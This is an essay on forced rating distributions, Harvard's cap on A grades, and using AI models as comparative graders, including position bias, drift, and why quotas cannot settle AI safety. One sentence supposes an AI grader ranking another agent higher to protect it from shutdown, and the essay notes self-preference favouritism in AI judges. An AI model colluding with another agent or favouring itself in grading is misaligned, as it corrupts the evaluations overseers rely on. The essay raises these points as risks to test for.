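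Heckman's *'A rushed and complicated system'* (2026) reports early complaints that managers are playing a numbers game and that the limit could pit teammates against each other. A division of the US tax agency has warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they get lower ratings, according to Heckman's *IRS says it needs top performers* (2026). Such a drop in effort would be the opposite of the laboratory result, where forced distributions raised output, but the warning shows only what managers fear. Wagner's *'It's The Price is Right'* (2026) reports a whistleblower's allegation that the US immigration agency imposed a forced distribution months before the ban ended.

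It is too early to tell whether the cap has made ratings more accurate, since this is the first year it has applied. A group of unions sued over the rules in August 2026, arguing that the changes to federal evaluations get around a 1978 civil service law (Wagner, *Unions*, 2026).

### Harvard's cap on A grades

Harvard will limit A grades in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four. The cap takes effect in fall 2027, but the dean of undergraduate education has urged faculty to follow it before then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Yale is also considering a cap, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

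In Harvard's philosophy courses, 30% of students got an A in 2015–16, 54% five years later, and 66% last year (Rinard 2026, *I Voted for the Cap on A's*). We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from lower standards and how much from better work, but it would be surprising if the share of students doing top work had more than doubled in ten years.

The four extra grades make the cap much looser in small courses:

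| Students in the course | A grades allowed | Share of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 200 | 44 | 22% |

This is a sensible way to handle small groups. Suppose 20% of Harvard students do work that deserves an A. A plain 20% cap would allow two A's in a course of ten, but in 32% of such courses more than two students would deserve an A. With six A's allowed, the chance that more than six students deserve one is less than one in 1,000.

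Under Harvard's grade cap, only ten of the 30 students in an advanced mathematics course can get an A, even if 24 do excellent work. The newspaper editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) argues that Harvard has confused a common standard with a common distribution. An A given under a fixed standard shows how well a student learned the subject, whereas an A under the cap also depends on who else took the course.

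Inflation can also move to the next grade down, because Harvard hasn't capped A-minuses. On the usual scale, where an A counts as 4.0 and an A-minus as 3.67, a professor with 100 students could give 24 A's and 76 A-minuses, and the course average would still be 3.75. Rinard wants everyone who does truly excellent work to get at least an A-minus. That is kind to students, but an A-minus could then cover much of the range that an A covers now.

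The cap is already leading some professors in music and other performance courses to replace general impressions with more concrete criteria, or to consider dropping letter grades. Clearer criteria might improve accuracy even without a cap. Dropping letter grades exempts a course from the cap but also stops it from distinguishing between its students.

*Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026) describes some students' fear of a milder version of the laboratory sabotage, in which classmates feed each other wrong answers. Yu expects cooperation to survive because many problem sets are too hard to do alone. She may be right about those courses, since students who mislead their study group lose its help. The incentive to mislead classmates is stronger just before an exam, when students no longer need the group.

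### Asking AI graders to compare

Ranking is easier to introduce with AI graders than with human raters, who may complain that it is unfair and have to work with the people they rank low. A developer can ask a grader to choose the better of two answers, or to put several in order, instead of scoring each one. This removes the effect of general leniency, as group-relative scoring does in training.

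Comparison also reduces bunching, as in the translation study *GRRM*, and produces far fewer ties, as in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*.

Comparisons should also be less sensitive to drift, meaning changes in severity over time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded essays more harshly than Sonnet 4.5 did, but lowering every essay's score by the same amount doesn't change which of two essays wins. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model on three sets of paired answers. From one release to the next, the share of pairs the model judged correctly changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine changes was significant.

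That doesn't guarantee the same ranking after an update, because two versions can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular pairs. Switching to a different size of model can matter more. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was right 46% of the time and the one with 4 billion was right 62%.

Comparing answers introduces a new problem, because the order in which the grader sees them can affect the verdict. When Yang, Hou and Yang swapped the two answers in each tricky pair, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict 32% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest release they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and count only the verdicts that agree, but this doubles the number of comparisons and would leave about one in seven of MiniMax's pairs undecided.

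Padding an answer with harmless filler also influenced the judges, though it affected stronger models less. Asking the same model to vote several times helped little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it mostly repeated its mistakes.

Comparing pieces of work does not remove favouritism and can increase it, as Pombal and colleagues found for self-preference. Deleting the writers' names may not be enough, because a grader could still recognise a familiar style.

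No published study appears to have tested whether stated consequences change an AI grader's rankings. A general reluctance to fail anyone should leave the ranking unchanged, since it raises every answer's score equally. But a grader acting to protect one particular agent from shutdown could rank that agent higher.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Comparing every pair of 20 papers in both orders takes 380 comparisons, and 100 papers take 9,900. A conference could save money by comparing only papers with similar scores, but the choice of pairs would then depend on the original scores.

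### Why a quota can't decide safety

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. Suppose eight of ten AI systems are unsafe and a regulator always fails the three that rank lowest. If the safety judge ranks them perfectly, all three failures are unsafe systems, but the other five unsafe systems pass. If the judge makes mistakes, more may pass. In general, when u systems are unsafe and the regulator fails k systems in total, at least u − k unsafe systems pass.

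The same rule is too harsh when most systems are safe. If only one of the ten is unsafe, the regulator still has to fail at least two safe ones.

A quota would also make each result depend on the other systems in the group. A developer could get a doubtful system approved by submitting several worse ones alongside it. If every system became more dangerous over the years, the failure rate would stay at 30%, so the regulator's figures would not show the change.

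Safety decisions need a fixed standard, such as a written policy and an anchor set. A developer could still use comparisons by asking the judge whether each response is safer than a fixed response that humans consider barely acceptable. Much of the judge's general leniency should cancel out because it applies to both responses, and the result wouldn't depend on which other systems were under review. The developer would still have to check for position effects and favouritism, and choose reference responses for each kind of risk.

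Ranking works better when the number of places is already limited. A conference with room for 50 talks has to choose 50 papers however good the submissions are, and a company with one vacancy can promote only one person. GPT-5 scored conference papers 2.5 points too high on average but ranked them about as well as a second human committee might, so its leniency would do little harm in choosing the talks. That leniency would matter a great deal if the conference wanted to reject every paper with a serious error.

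Some decisions need both a standard and a ranking. A research funder can reject the proposals that aren't sound, then rank the rest and fund them in order until the money runs out. If the sound proposals don't use all the money, the funder should keep the remainder for the next round.
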